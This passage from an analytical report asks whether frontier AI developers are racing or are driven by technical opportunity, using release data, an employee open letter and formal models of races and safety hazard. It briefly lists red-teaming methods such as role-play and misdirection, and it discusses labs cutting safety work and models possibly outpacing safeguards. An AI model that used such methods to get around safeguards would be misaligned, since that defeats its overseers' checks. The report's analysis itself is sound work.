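# Distinguishing an AI race from rapid progress driven by technical opportunity

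## What does it mean to say that AI developers are racing?

People who say that AI developers are racing usually mean that companies or countries build powerful AI faster or less carefully than they otherwise would because others are building it too. Much of the same speed also fits a simpler explanation, which is that AI research may improve systems and raise revenue so much that a company would move just as fast without competitors. The difference matters to anyone who wants to slow AI development, because an agreement among companies reduces the pressure they put on one another but does little to slow a company that would have moved fast anyway.

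A few companies are *frontier developers*, meaning that they train AI models at or near the highest capability available. The American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, with its laboratory Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are close behind.

Developers first train a model by using large numbers of specialised chips to adjust its internal numbers, called *weights*, over weeks or months. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Developers can then release the model to outsiders through an app, through an interface for other companies' software, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. They can also keep it for their own staff. Inc. Russia, relaying an Axios investigation, reported Anthropic's view that withholding a model from the public does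 not make it safe, because risks remain when employees use it inside the company.

Safety work continues throughout training and intensifies before release. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes the usual methods. Evaluators give the model harmful or misleading requests and record whether it refuses. In *red-teaming*, researchers try to get around its safeguards with role-play, misdirection and repeated questioning. OpenAI combines automated tests with expert review under its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind combines them with specialist teams of human attackers. Most of this testing happens inside the companies. Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls on whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Safety work takes staff, computing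 power and time that a company could use to launch earlier. Outsiders rarely learn how much of each a company used, so it can cut safety work without the public finding out.

### A claim about what would have happened

An AI developer is *racing* if competition leads it to move faster, or do less safety work, than it would if it had no rivals or if one rule bound all developers. It may do either without the other. The claim is counterfactual because it compares what the developer did with what it would have done in different circumstances. A launch calendar shows only what the developer did, so it can't establish that the developer was racing.

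The competing explanation is *technical opportunity*, meaning how much capability or revenue an extra unit of research, computing power or time yields, whatever rivals do. In 2026 the source of opportunity that people in the industry discussed most was AI that helps to do AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee, described the same change in his own work, saying that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wishes they were harder to find. Both remarks could apply to a developer with no rivals. Opportunity and racing can also occur together, and a rich opportunity may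 intensify a race because a company that falls behind then has more to lose.

Four invented developers show how the two come apart. All the figures are made up.

| Developer | Months between releases | Same, without rivals | Weeks of safety testing | Same, without rivals | Racing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| Birch | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | No |
| Cedar | 12 | 18 | 6 | 14 | Yes |
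| Elm | 6 | 6 (it has none) | 1 | 1 | No |

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each release a product every three months after four weeks of testing, and an outsider could not tell them apart. Alder fits the usual picture of a racing developer. It keeps this schedule because it fears losing customers to a competitor, and it has halved its testing to do so. Birch would behave the same way if every competitor closed, because its research yields a better product every three months and it has always thought four weeks of testing enough.

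Cedar looks slow because it produces only one model a year. It is short of chips, and its method is hard to improve. Without competition, it would take eighteen months per model and test for fourteen weeks. Because of a competitor's plans, it does eight weeks less safety work on each model, twice the reduction at Alder. An observer who looked for racing among the fastest companies would overlook Cedar.

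Elm is a sole developer that tests for one week because its managers find testing dull and expensive. It may be the most dangerous of the four, but it is not racing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, also lists race dynamics and corporate indifference as separate factors that make every other risk worse. Progress can also be too fast for a developer to keep its models safe, even if it has no rival in mind. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

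The definition of racing contains two comparisons, "without rivals" and "under a rule binding all", and they can give different answers. Suppose Elm is careless and would test for only one week even without rivals. If a legislature requires every developer to test for eight weeks, Elm's testing rises from one week to eight, and someone who looked only at that change would conclude that Elm had been racing. The comparison with a common rule should therefore count only the slowdown that a developer would have chosen for itself if it had been sure that everyone else would do the same. Elm would not have chosen to slow down even then, so none of its extra testing counts as an effect of rivals.

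The answers can also differ because developers learn from one another. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, give the example of o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, released in September 2024. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek released a reasoning model of its own. Suppose a developer releases a model every three months. Without rivals, it would have to make every discovery itself and would take nine months. With rivals but under a common testing rule that it welcomed, it would take four. The developer is therefore six months faster than it would be without rivals, but only one month faster than it would be under the common rule. The five-month difference comes from borrowing rivals' ideas, which the developer did not feel pressed to do.

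People who complain of a race in 2026 mostly have the common rule in mind. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share-listing documents, concludes that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will pace its development only if the whole industry does. Formal models of races include a similar case. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which, under some conditions, both players would rather pause but neither does because each fears the other will continue.

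### Competition, investors and a sense of mission

Rivalry speeds up work in many industries without prompting calls for a treaty. A company that fears for its market share may hire more engineers, drop a marginal project, or run its safety tests in parallel, and so ship sooner with the same care. This still meets the definition of racing, because rivals caused the extra speed. That is a good reason to record speed and safety work separately. Extra speed with no loss of safety work is ordinary competition, while most of the alarm in 2026 is about haste that reduces safety.

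The distinction between racing and rapid progress is not always clear. A developer may keep its testing per model constant and still leave less time between models for anyone to study what went wrong. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic (alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), wrote in July 2026 that safety teams must sprint every few months to head off new risks.

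Competition can also lead developers to do more safety work, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He reports that those companies, almost without fail, then take more interest in the practice. Amodei has an interest in making this claim, but the mechanism is plausible enough.

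Investors also push developers to move quickly. Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry's self-regulation, describes developers in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* as racing for both market share and investors' cash. These pressures differ because even a monopolist must show its shareholders growth, especially if it has signed long contracts for computing power. NDTV Profit notes that Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slow growth alone could strain its finances.

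Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October, and David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI". On Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the business plan in that filing is recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. Technical opportunity, investors and rivals all appear in this plan, so it is hard to separate them as causes.

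A sense of mission can also make a developer hurry. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, and that he feels the urgency of AI's medical promise personally. Someone with that motive would hurry even without competitors. But a mission can depend on rivals too. Bau (2026), in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, summarises Amodei's strategy as building the most powerful AI first, so that a careful company sets the norms. That strategy makes sense only if a less careful company might otherwise get there first. Amodei rejects that reading, saying that the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He does grant that the strategy works better for the company in the lead and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as an admission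 that Anthropic is racing.

### What a measure of racing has to do

AI developers can have many reasons to hurry, so it is easy to measure the wrong one. *Construct validity* is the extent to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure rather than something correlated with it. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for traits such as intelligence or anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. They required a measure to agree with other signs of the same trait and to differ from measures of other traits easily confused with it.

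Release cadence, the time between successive model releases, is a poor measure of racing. It ranks Alder and Birch equally and Cedar last, so it gets Birch and Cedar wrong. Adding similar measures does not help. When a technology is profitable, releases, hiring and spending on chips rise together, so all three can agree perfectly while tracking technical opportunity rather than racing. A measure of racing has to be low for Birch, which is fast for its own reasons, and high for Cedar, which is racing but slow.

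Another approach is to count how often managers cite a competitor when they explain a launch date or a shortened test. This distinguishes Alder from Birch if managers are candid, rather than using a rival as a convenient excuse. Staff testimony has a milder version of this weakness, since people also say "race" when they only mean that things are moving fast.

### Who says there is a race, and who objects

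The case for a race nonetheless starts with testimony, because much of it comes from inside the companies. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published a short open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counted 1,224 signatures. Fortune (2026) reported that the senior signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

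The signers write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They say each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing frontier AI development, but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

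OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told journalists that the company had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Mowshowitz quotes a tally, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing.

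In the joint letter, the signers write about pressure and speed but do not claim that any company has already cut safety work. Some of them do claim this in their individual comments. *Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), reproduces the 70 comments that were public under the letter on the day it appeared. Jon Wolverton, a Google engineer, writes that competition seems to constrain all the labs to minimise their work on catastrophic risks. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous, but says he has seen it put pressure on labs to cut corners on safety. Other commenters write only about speed. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, calls the race deadly and says that no individual actor is willing to stop alone. Some comments describe technical opportunity at least as much as rivalry. Alex Cloud of Anthropic recalls writing code by hand a year earlier,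 and now gives Claude high-level instructions and lets it run the experiments.

People outside the companies have taken up the same description. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports industry insiders' view that the race for supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. In a statement posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers who led the writing of three American state laws on frontier AI urged the labs to cooperate against the risk from their "rush" to build highly capable systems before solving alignment and safety.

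Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute thinks many of the AI safety concerns are genuine, but he questions the motives of the companies calling for restraint. In an interview for Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he says these companies have weak defences against cheaper competitors, which gives them a commercial interest in rules that would slow everyone.

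Arbel and Tokson object to describing AI competition between the United States and China as a race, a description American officials use to argue against regulation. Their first objection is that it is false. A race has a finish line, such as the Moon landing in the space race, and AI has none. A runner who speeds up leaves the others behind, but in AI the leader's advances spread through publications, staff who change jobs, and *distillation* (training one model on another's outputs), so when the leader speeds up, competitors often do too. They also do not expect a lead to bring lasting economic dominance, because customers switch easily between models and AI products show few of the network effects that lock users in.

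Arbel and Tokson address two arguments that a lead in AI could last. Leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that etch advanced chips have lasted for decades, but those leads depend on factories and on know-how that is hard to copy. Recursive self-improvement might also let a leader's advantage compound, but only if its returns are exponential, and Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity instead.

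Arbel and Tokson accept that the belief in a race changes behaviour. They think it weakens safety and can become true, because each country sees the other's investment as a threat and responds in kind. Without the race framing, they write, "normal competitive pressures would continue to hold" between companies, but developers would have more time to test their systems, if only to avoid being sued. On their account, the framing either puts real pressure on labs or gives an excuse to those that neglect safety for reasons of their own.

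## Why do fast releases and heavy spending not show a race?

Developers release new models every week or so, and they spend more each year on chips to train and run them. Technical opportunity could produce both without any rivals, so they don't show that developers are racing, though people who think so often cite them first.

### How often developers release models

Segreto's *The Release Clock* (2026) dates 67 flagship releases by seven developers between March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and July 2026. The average gap between consecutive releases across all seven developers fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026.

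As Segreto points out, much of that fall happened because more companies entered the field. Seven companies' combined releases come close together even if each company releases slowly. The average gap between a single developer's releases is a better guide, and it shrank too. OpenAI's fell from 103 days in 2024 to 52 in 2025 and 35 in 2026, and Anthropic's fell from 116 to 55 to 29.

Counts this small depend on which models count as flagships. *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), a blog post by SwiftAlerts, leaves out minor versions. It agrees with Segreto that Anthropic and OpenAI sped up, but it shows Google releasing models rapidly in the spring of 2026, when Segreto shows the gap between Google's releases widening. Both state that Meta had released no frontier model since April 2025, although it released Muse Spark in April 2026. A wider definition gives far larger numbers. GovAI's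 *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic since 2018. Launch dates also move for many reasons unrelated to rivals. GovAI, a research institute, studied why some of these models reached Europe late or never. It found 68 such cases, tentatively attributed 56 to regulation, and attributed nine others mainly to causes such as a shortage of computing power or an unfinished product.

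*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures how long a developer takes to beat its own best score on a *benchmark*, a standard test of AI ability, rather than how often it launches models. The paper uses data on eight developers and gives separate figures for five. The median wait was 2.6 months for OpenAI, 2.9 for Anthropic, 3.0 for xAI (now SpaceXAI), 3.6 for Google and 4.8 for Meta, whose figure is less reliable because Meta appears on fewer benchmarks. The paper pools the years 2023 to 2026 to get a single typical value for a simulation, so its figures can't show whether any developer sped up. Four of the five developers typically beat their own records every three months or so, which might be because they are racing or simply because a better model takes that long to make.

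### Faster progress or smaller steps

More frequent releases could mean that AI is improving faster, or that developers now spread the same improvement over more releases. An index from the research organisation Epoch AI helps distinguish the two. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) gets 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) gets 150. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, the best score has risen in a straight line at about 14 points a year. Over the same period, the gap between flagship releases shrank from about four weeks to about one. If each release had still added as much to the score, the line would have curved sharply upwards.

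Epoch's dated scores allow the same check on one company. Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic raised its own best score three times, about every 120 days and by about 5.1 points each time. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it raised its best score eight times, about every 59 days and by about 2.6 points each time. The improvements came about twice as often but were about half as large, so Anthropic's gain per year hardly changed, from 15.5 points to 16.1.

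OpenAI's record is harder to interpret because the size of its apparent acceleration depends on the starting model. Its scores rose 11.5 points a year between o1 (December 2024) and GPT-5, and 16.5 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026). Starting from o1-mini, released three months before o1, raises the earlier rate to 14.8. Epoch's margin of error on a recent score is usually two or three points either way, about as large as the typical gain from one release to the next, so comparisons over a few months are unreliable.

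Segreto suggests that developers stopped saving improvements for an annual flagship and began to release partial upgrades, a change that a company can make only once. Google may be doing the same. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests and ranks models, said that Gemini 4 Neon further sped up Google's release schedule and brought a small gain in intelligence.

Faster releases don't necessarily mean less safety testing. A developer that releases models three times as often, each with a third of the improvement, could test each one for a third of the time and still do the same amount of testing in a year. Comparing only the days of testing per model would misleadingly suggest a cut of two-thirds. Whether the shorter tests are enough depends on how much new danger each small step brings, which can't be inferred from release dates.

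AI progress did accelerate, but the acceleration coincided with the new technique behind reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability, checked how well each curve predicted later data, and corrected for the way frequent releases can look like faster progress. Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

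The measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. This makes it easy to improve on them with *reinforcement learning*, in which developers reward a model for correct answers. Every developer could use this method, so it is a good candidate for a *shared cause*, a change that reaches all developers at once and makes them act alike without reacting to one another.

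Short leads are another popular sign of a race, but the new leader often comes from the same company as the old one. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 topped Epoch's index for about a year, and the models that have led since February 2024 have typically lasted about seven weeks. Epoch's list of record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026 contains thirteen models, ten of them from OpenAI, and in seven of the twelve handovers OpenAI replaced its own model. Fear of the next Gemini might explain these quick replacements, but so might a research programme that produces a better model every two months.

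The latest scores could mean the index is rising faster. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Globaia, a site that charts the index, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November, a rise that would take about seven months at the usual rate. But one model is not enough to establish a new trend, and Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models, which can shift earlier scores by a few points.

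### The case for opportunity

The strongest argument that developers would hurry even without rivals is that AI research produces such large gains. A researcher writing in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* gives a best guess that software progress cuts the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability about tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. He calls the evidence shoddy, because the estimates rest on few models and companies rarely disclose how much computing power they used. But even a twofold yearly gain is a large reward for any company that continues its research.

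He attributes much of the gain to better training data and to methods that help more at larger scale. In one experiment, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM when trained with 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as many operations. When methods behave like this, even a company without competitors has a reason to buy more chips once it has a good method, and having more chips increases its gain from the next one.

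Epoch estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Companies' capital spending on these chips is as consistent with high returns as with a fear of falling behind.

Developers also use their current models to build the next ones. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each improvement takes more total work, because machines take over more of the work from people, whose time is scarce. Programmers and their AI agents saved 7.38 billion code changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Epoch reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. That computing power goes to OpenAI's own staff, so at least part of the company's spending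 pays for faster research rather than for winning customers.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, argued in June 2026 that if AI improves itself even slightly, the companies that have such AI should release faster. He thought this was happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts checked its release counts and found the pattern he described, with the rate of releases roughly tripling at Anthropic and more than doubling at OpenAI. An industry-wide fear of losing should have sped up every company, so the difference is weak evidence that technical opportunity is driving the faster releases. But as SwiftAlerts acknowledges, more money, better management or a decision to ship more often would produce the same increase. Competitive pressure may also be uneven, because the two leading companies have the most to fear from each other.

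Revenue growth is also consistent with either explanation. Anthropic's annualised revenue, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, was about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and over $47 billion in May 2026. Customers plainly value the product, and a sole supplier with that growth would want to expand. But Segreto argues that a developer that slows its releases will lose business to competitors within a quarter. Total revenue doesn't show how much of one developer's gain comes from another's loss.

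### How both explanations produce the same testing time

Suppose a developer has trained an AI model and must choose how many days, m, to test it before launch. Testing improves the model because evaluators find faults and engineers fix them, but evaluators find the easy faults first. After m days, the model's quality is 1 − e^(−km), where k measures how quickly testing finds faults.

Waiting has a price. Even without rivals, each day of delay costs a share r of the launch's value, because customers go unserved and work on the next model starts later. If the developer has a rival, there is also a chance h each day that the rival launches something similar first, and in this simple version the developer then earns nothing. The expected value of launching after m days is

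(1 − e^(−km)) · e^(−(r+h)m)

Another day of testing is worthwhile as long as it raises quality by a larger proportion than it lowers the rest of the value. The two balance when k·e^(−km) = (r+h)·(1 − e^(−km)), which gives the best testing time:

m = (1/k) · ln(1 + k/(r+h))

The loss from delay and the threat from the rival enter the model only as a sum, r + h. Even someone who observes m and knows k can work out only the sum, not r and h separately. All the figures in the table are made up.

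| Developer's situation | k | r | h | Days of testing | Quality at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay is cheap, no rival | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 | 36 | 0.83 |
| Delay is cheap, with a rival | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 25 | 0.71 |
| Delay is expensive, no rival | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 | 25 | 0.71 |
| Delay is cheap, no rival, better tests | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 | 24 | 0.91 |

The developer with a rival tests for 25 days instead of 36 and ships a worse product. It is racing in the full sense, because it would test for 36 days if the rival vanished. The developer with no rival also tests for 25 days and ships a product of the same quality, but it does so because delay is expensive.

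The developer in the last row tests for the shortest time of the four but ships the best product, because its tests find faults twice as fast. Automated testing could have this effect, so it would also be a mistake to assume that fewer days of testing mean less safety.

Under the formula, a market 47 times as large multiplies the value of launching on any date by 47, so the best date doesn't change. High revenue shortens testing only if it raises the share of value lost with each day of delay. That may well happen when a new AI model speeds up work on its successor, but the size of the market isn't evidence that it does.

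The model simplifies how companies compete. A developer that launches second rarely ends up with nothing, and a rival's launch date depends on what the rival expects the developer to do. Because the model treats h as fixed, it can't be used to measure the threat from a rival.

### The reflection problem

In 1993 the economist Charles Manski described a general form of this difficulty, which he called the *reflection problem*. Pupils in the same class tend to get similar marks, which may be because they influence one another or because they share a good teacher. Manski compared the researcher to someone who sees a person and their mirror image move together and, knowing nothing about mirrors, has to work out which one causes the other to move.

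For AI, the question is how much of a developer's speed is a *rival effect*, the part caused by what a rival does or is expected to do, and how much comes from a shared cause. Suppose several identical developers each make c releases a year for their own reasons, plus b extra releases for every one that their average rival makes. Each then makes s = c + b·s releases, so s = c/(1 − b). Now suppose every developer goes from six releases a year to twelve, close to what Anthropic did between 2025 and 2026. It may be that c rose from 6 to 12 with no rival effect, or that c stayed at 6 while b rose from zero to a half. A mixture, with c at 9 and b at a quarter, also gives twelve. More release counts like these can't separate the three explanations, because all of them fit equally well. An event that changes one developer's circumstances and leaves the others' alone would help.

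Similar model quality also does not by itself show that companies are copying or chasing one another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 points of one another in March 2026 on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the top company's model to the fourth company's only about 53% of the time.

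*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) shows how developers can end up with similar AI models. In its mathematical model, developers divide investment among abilities such as coding and mathematics, and each tries to beat the others in head-to-head comparisons at the lowest cost. If developers turn investment into ability in similar ways, the same choices suit them all, and this shared cause makes their AI models similar.

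But being scored on the same measure can lead even developers with very different methods to build similar models. In one of the paper's examples, two developers compete on two abilities, the second of which makes up 65% of the score. Both can choose between two kinds of investment, and each spends everything on a different one. Both finish about fourteen times as strong in the second ability as in the first, so their models have almost identical profiles. An outsider who saw only the models might suspect copying, although from the budgets alone they would expect the models to have little in common.

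Raman and colleagues assume that developers care about beating rivals, so their model can't show whether they do. Their data do suggest that rivals matter. On Arena and on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, they found that developers improve most in the categories where they lag behind competitors. But this pattern could also arise because the first few gains in a neglected category are easier to make than later ones.

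### Launches on the same day

Scientists have often made the same discovery at about the same time, and both opportunity and rivalry can play a part. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection separately, after collecting species in the tropics and reading Malthus on population. Darwin had kept the theory mostly to himself for about twenty years when Wallace's essay reached him in June 1858, and he published *On the Origin of Species* seventeen months later. Shared circumstances led both men to the idea, but Darwin published when he did because of Wallace.

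Reasoning models were also released close together. By Epoch's dates, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each released one between 20 January and 24 February 2025. This could have happened without a race, because all four had known since o1's release the previous September that the approach worked, and companies that begin similar projects at a similar time tend to finish at a similar time. Competitive pressure may still have determined the week each company chose.

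On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. Epoch scores them at 155.0 and 156.2, with overlapping margins of error. Training takes weeks or months, so neither company could have built its model in response to the other's. But a company can change its launch date at short notice, so a same-day launch can at most be evidence that a rival influenced the date.

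Same-day releases may not even be evidence that one company was reacting to the other. In the year to the end of July 2026, Epoch lists eleven days on which OpenAI released a model and eleven on which Anthropic did. All of OpenAI's fell on a Tuesday or a Thursday, as did seven of Anthropic's. If Anthropic had picked those seven at random from the year's Tuesdays and Thursdays, it would have had about a 55% chance of matching at least one OpenAI date and about a 16% chance of matching two or more. The two companies matched twice, on 5 August 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, and on 5 February 2026. Chance and a shared preference for midweek launches could account for both dates. One company may still have been reacting to the other, but matches this likely to happen by chance are poor evidence of it.

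The launches of 22 September 2026 are harder to attribute to chance because they came within hours of each other. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI followed shortly afterwards with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The heads of both companies had called for slower development days earlier. OpenAI may have had its models ready and brought the announcement forward to share the attention, or it may equally have planned for weeks to launch that day.

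All three models were cheaper alternatives to their makers' most powerful ones. The newspaper reported that both companies needed returns on very large investments and faced stiff competition from low-cost models, particularly Chinese ones. That competition would be a shared cause that explains why Anthropic and OpenAI launched the same sort of product at once without either reacting to the other. It would also be a rivalry with companies such as DeepSeek.

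## How much extra speed do formal models attribute to rivalry?

Several economists have estimated how much rivalry speeds up AI development by writing a developer's incentives as equations, removing the competitors and calculating how much slower the developer would go. They use models because nobody can observe a company like OpenAI working without competitors. Their answers depend heavily on what they assume about the technology and the prize for being ahead.

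### Races for a patent

Economists began modelling research as a race in the late 1970s, to find out whether an industry of many companies invents sooner than a monopoly does. In the models of Glenn Loury (1979) and of Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980), the first company to make a discovery wins a prize of known size, such as a patent, and the others win nothing. Companies that spend more have a better chance of making the discovery in any given year. The size of the prize and the return on spending make up the technical opportunity, and both stay the same however many companies take part, so a rival adds only the risk that another company makes the discovery first.

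A small example in the style of Lee and Wilde, with invented figures, shows how much that risk can matter. A company chooses its discovery rate h, and pays h²/2 a year until somebody succeeds. The prize is worth V, the company discounts the future at a rate r of 10% a year, and its rivals' discovery rates add up to a. Its best choice is

h = √((r + a)² + 2V(r + a)) − (r + a)

| Prize (V) | Rivals | Discovery rate of each company | Average months until someone succeeds |
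|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.36 | 33 |
| 1 | One | 0.70 | 9 |
| 3 | None | 0.68 | 18 |
| 3 | One | 2.03 | 3 |

With a prize of 1, a single company takes 33 months on average and two companies take 9. Two companies that ignored each other would take 17 months, so only the drop from 17 months to 9 is the rival effect.

A company with a rival and a prize of 1 works about as hard as one with no rival and a prize of 3, so effort is no better than testing time at showing whether a rival matters.

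Whether a new rival leads companies to spend more or less on research depends on when they pay for it. In Loury's model, companies pay for everything at the outset. Once two companies are competing, each newcomer leads the others to spend less, although the industry as a whole still makes the discovery sooner. In Lee and Wilde's model, companies pay as they go, and each newcomer leads the others to spend more. AI developers do some of both, since they sign long contracts for computing power and then decide month by month how much of it to use for research.

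A rival may also exert no pressure. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, found conditions under which a company with any head start, however small, can shut out its rivals because they have no way to overtake it. Competition survives if research has several stages and a laggard can leap ahead at one of them, or if companies can't fully see each other's work. AI research has both features, so on this theory several developers should stay in the race.

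### Giving up safety to win

The patent models include no risk of disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, adds one, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety level, builds the powerful AI. The probability of avoiding disaster equals that team's safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures how much it minds losing.

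Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore lets the leader win as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or full safety if its lead is large enough. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If μ is also 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because more teams mean a smaller average gap between the top two.

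In this model a larger μ makes the race safer, because it widens the gaps in capability and gives the leader more room to be careful. But the three researchers built the conclusion that rivals cause the danger into the model. A team on its own would lose nothing by choosing full safety and so would choose it, which means a careless sole developer like Elm can't arise. The teams also choose only once, so the model shows how much rivalry reduces safety but not how many months it saves.

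### Putting a clock on the race

Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates the extra speed from rivalry in months in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The paper models three developers during a *takeoff*, the period between the arrival of an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

At full speed, each developer uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research. Total computing power doubles every six months whatever the developer does, and quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace of progress. Research also becomes ten times as productive over the takeoff as the models improve. At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the second half of the capability gain comes in the last three. Halving the capability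 research share to 25% delays the finish by four months, because a slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches each stage.

The danger at any moment, which Gan calls the *hazard*, is

λ = (h + k·v) · e^(−S)

Here h is the monthly danger of using a model of a given capability, v is the speed at which capability rises, and k is the danger of each step to a more capable model whose properties nobody yet knows. S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. H is the total hazard over the takeoff, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

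Going slower gives safety knowledge time to build up, but it also keeps dangerous models in use for more months. Gan calls the net reduction in H from one more month of delay the *value of a month*. At full speed it is 0.083. Extra knowledge lowers H by about 0.11, and longer exposure raises it by nearly 0.03.

A developer accepts another month of delay only if the value of that month is higher than a threshold, or *hurdle*. For N developers the hurdle is

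N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

The r is the discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. A developer values the same reward slightly less if it arrives later. If one rule bound all three developers, discounting would be their only reason to hurry, because a common delay would leave their relative positions unchanged.

The threshold is multiplied by N because a catastrophe at any developer ruins all of them. With three developers, each causes a third of the risk, so one that slows down alone removes only a third of the risk that a common slowdown would, but still bears the full loss from its own delay. It will therefore wait only if the benefit of a common slowdown is at least three times that loss, which raises the threshold from 0.25% to 0.75%.

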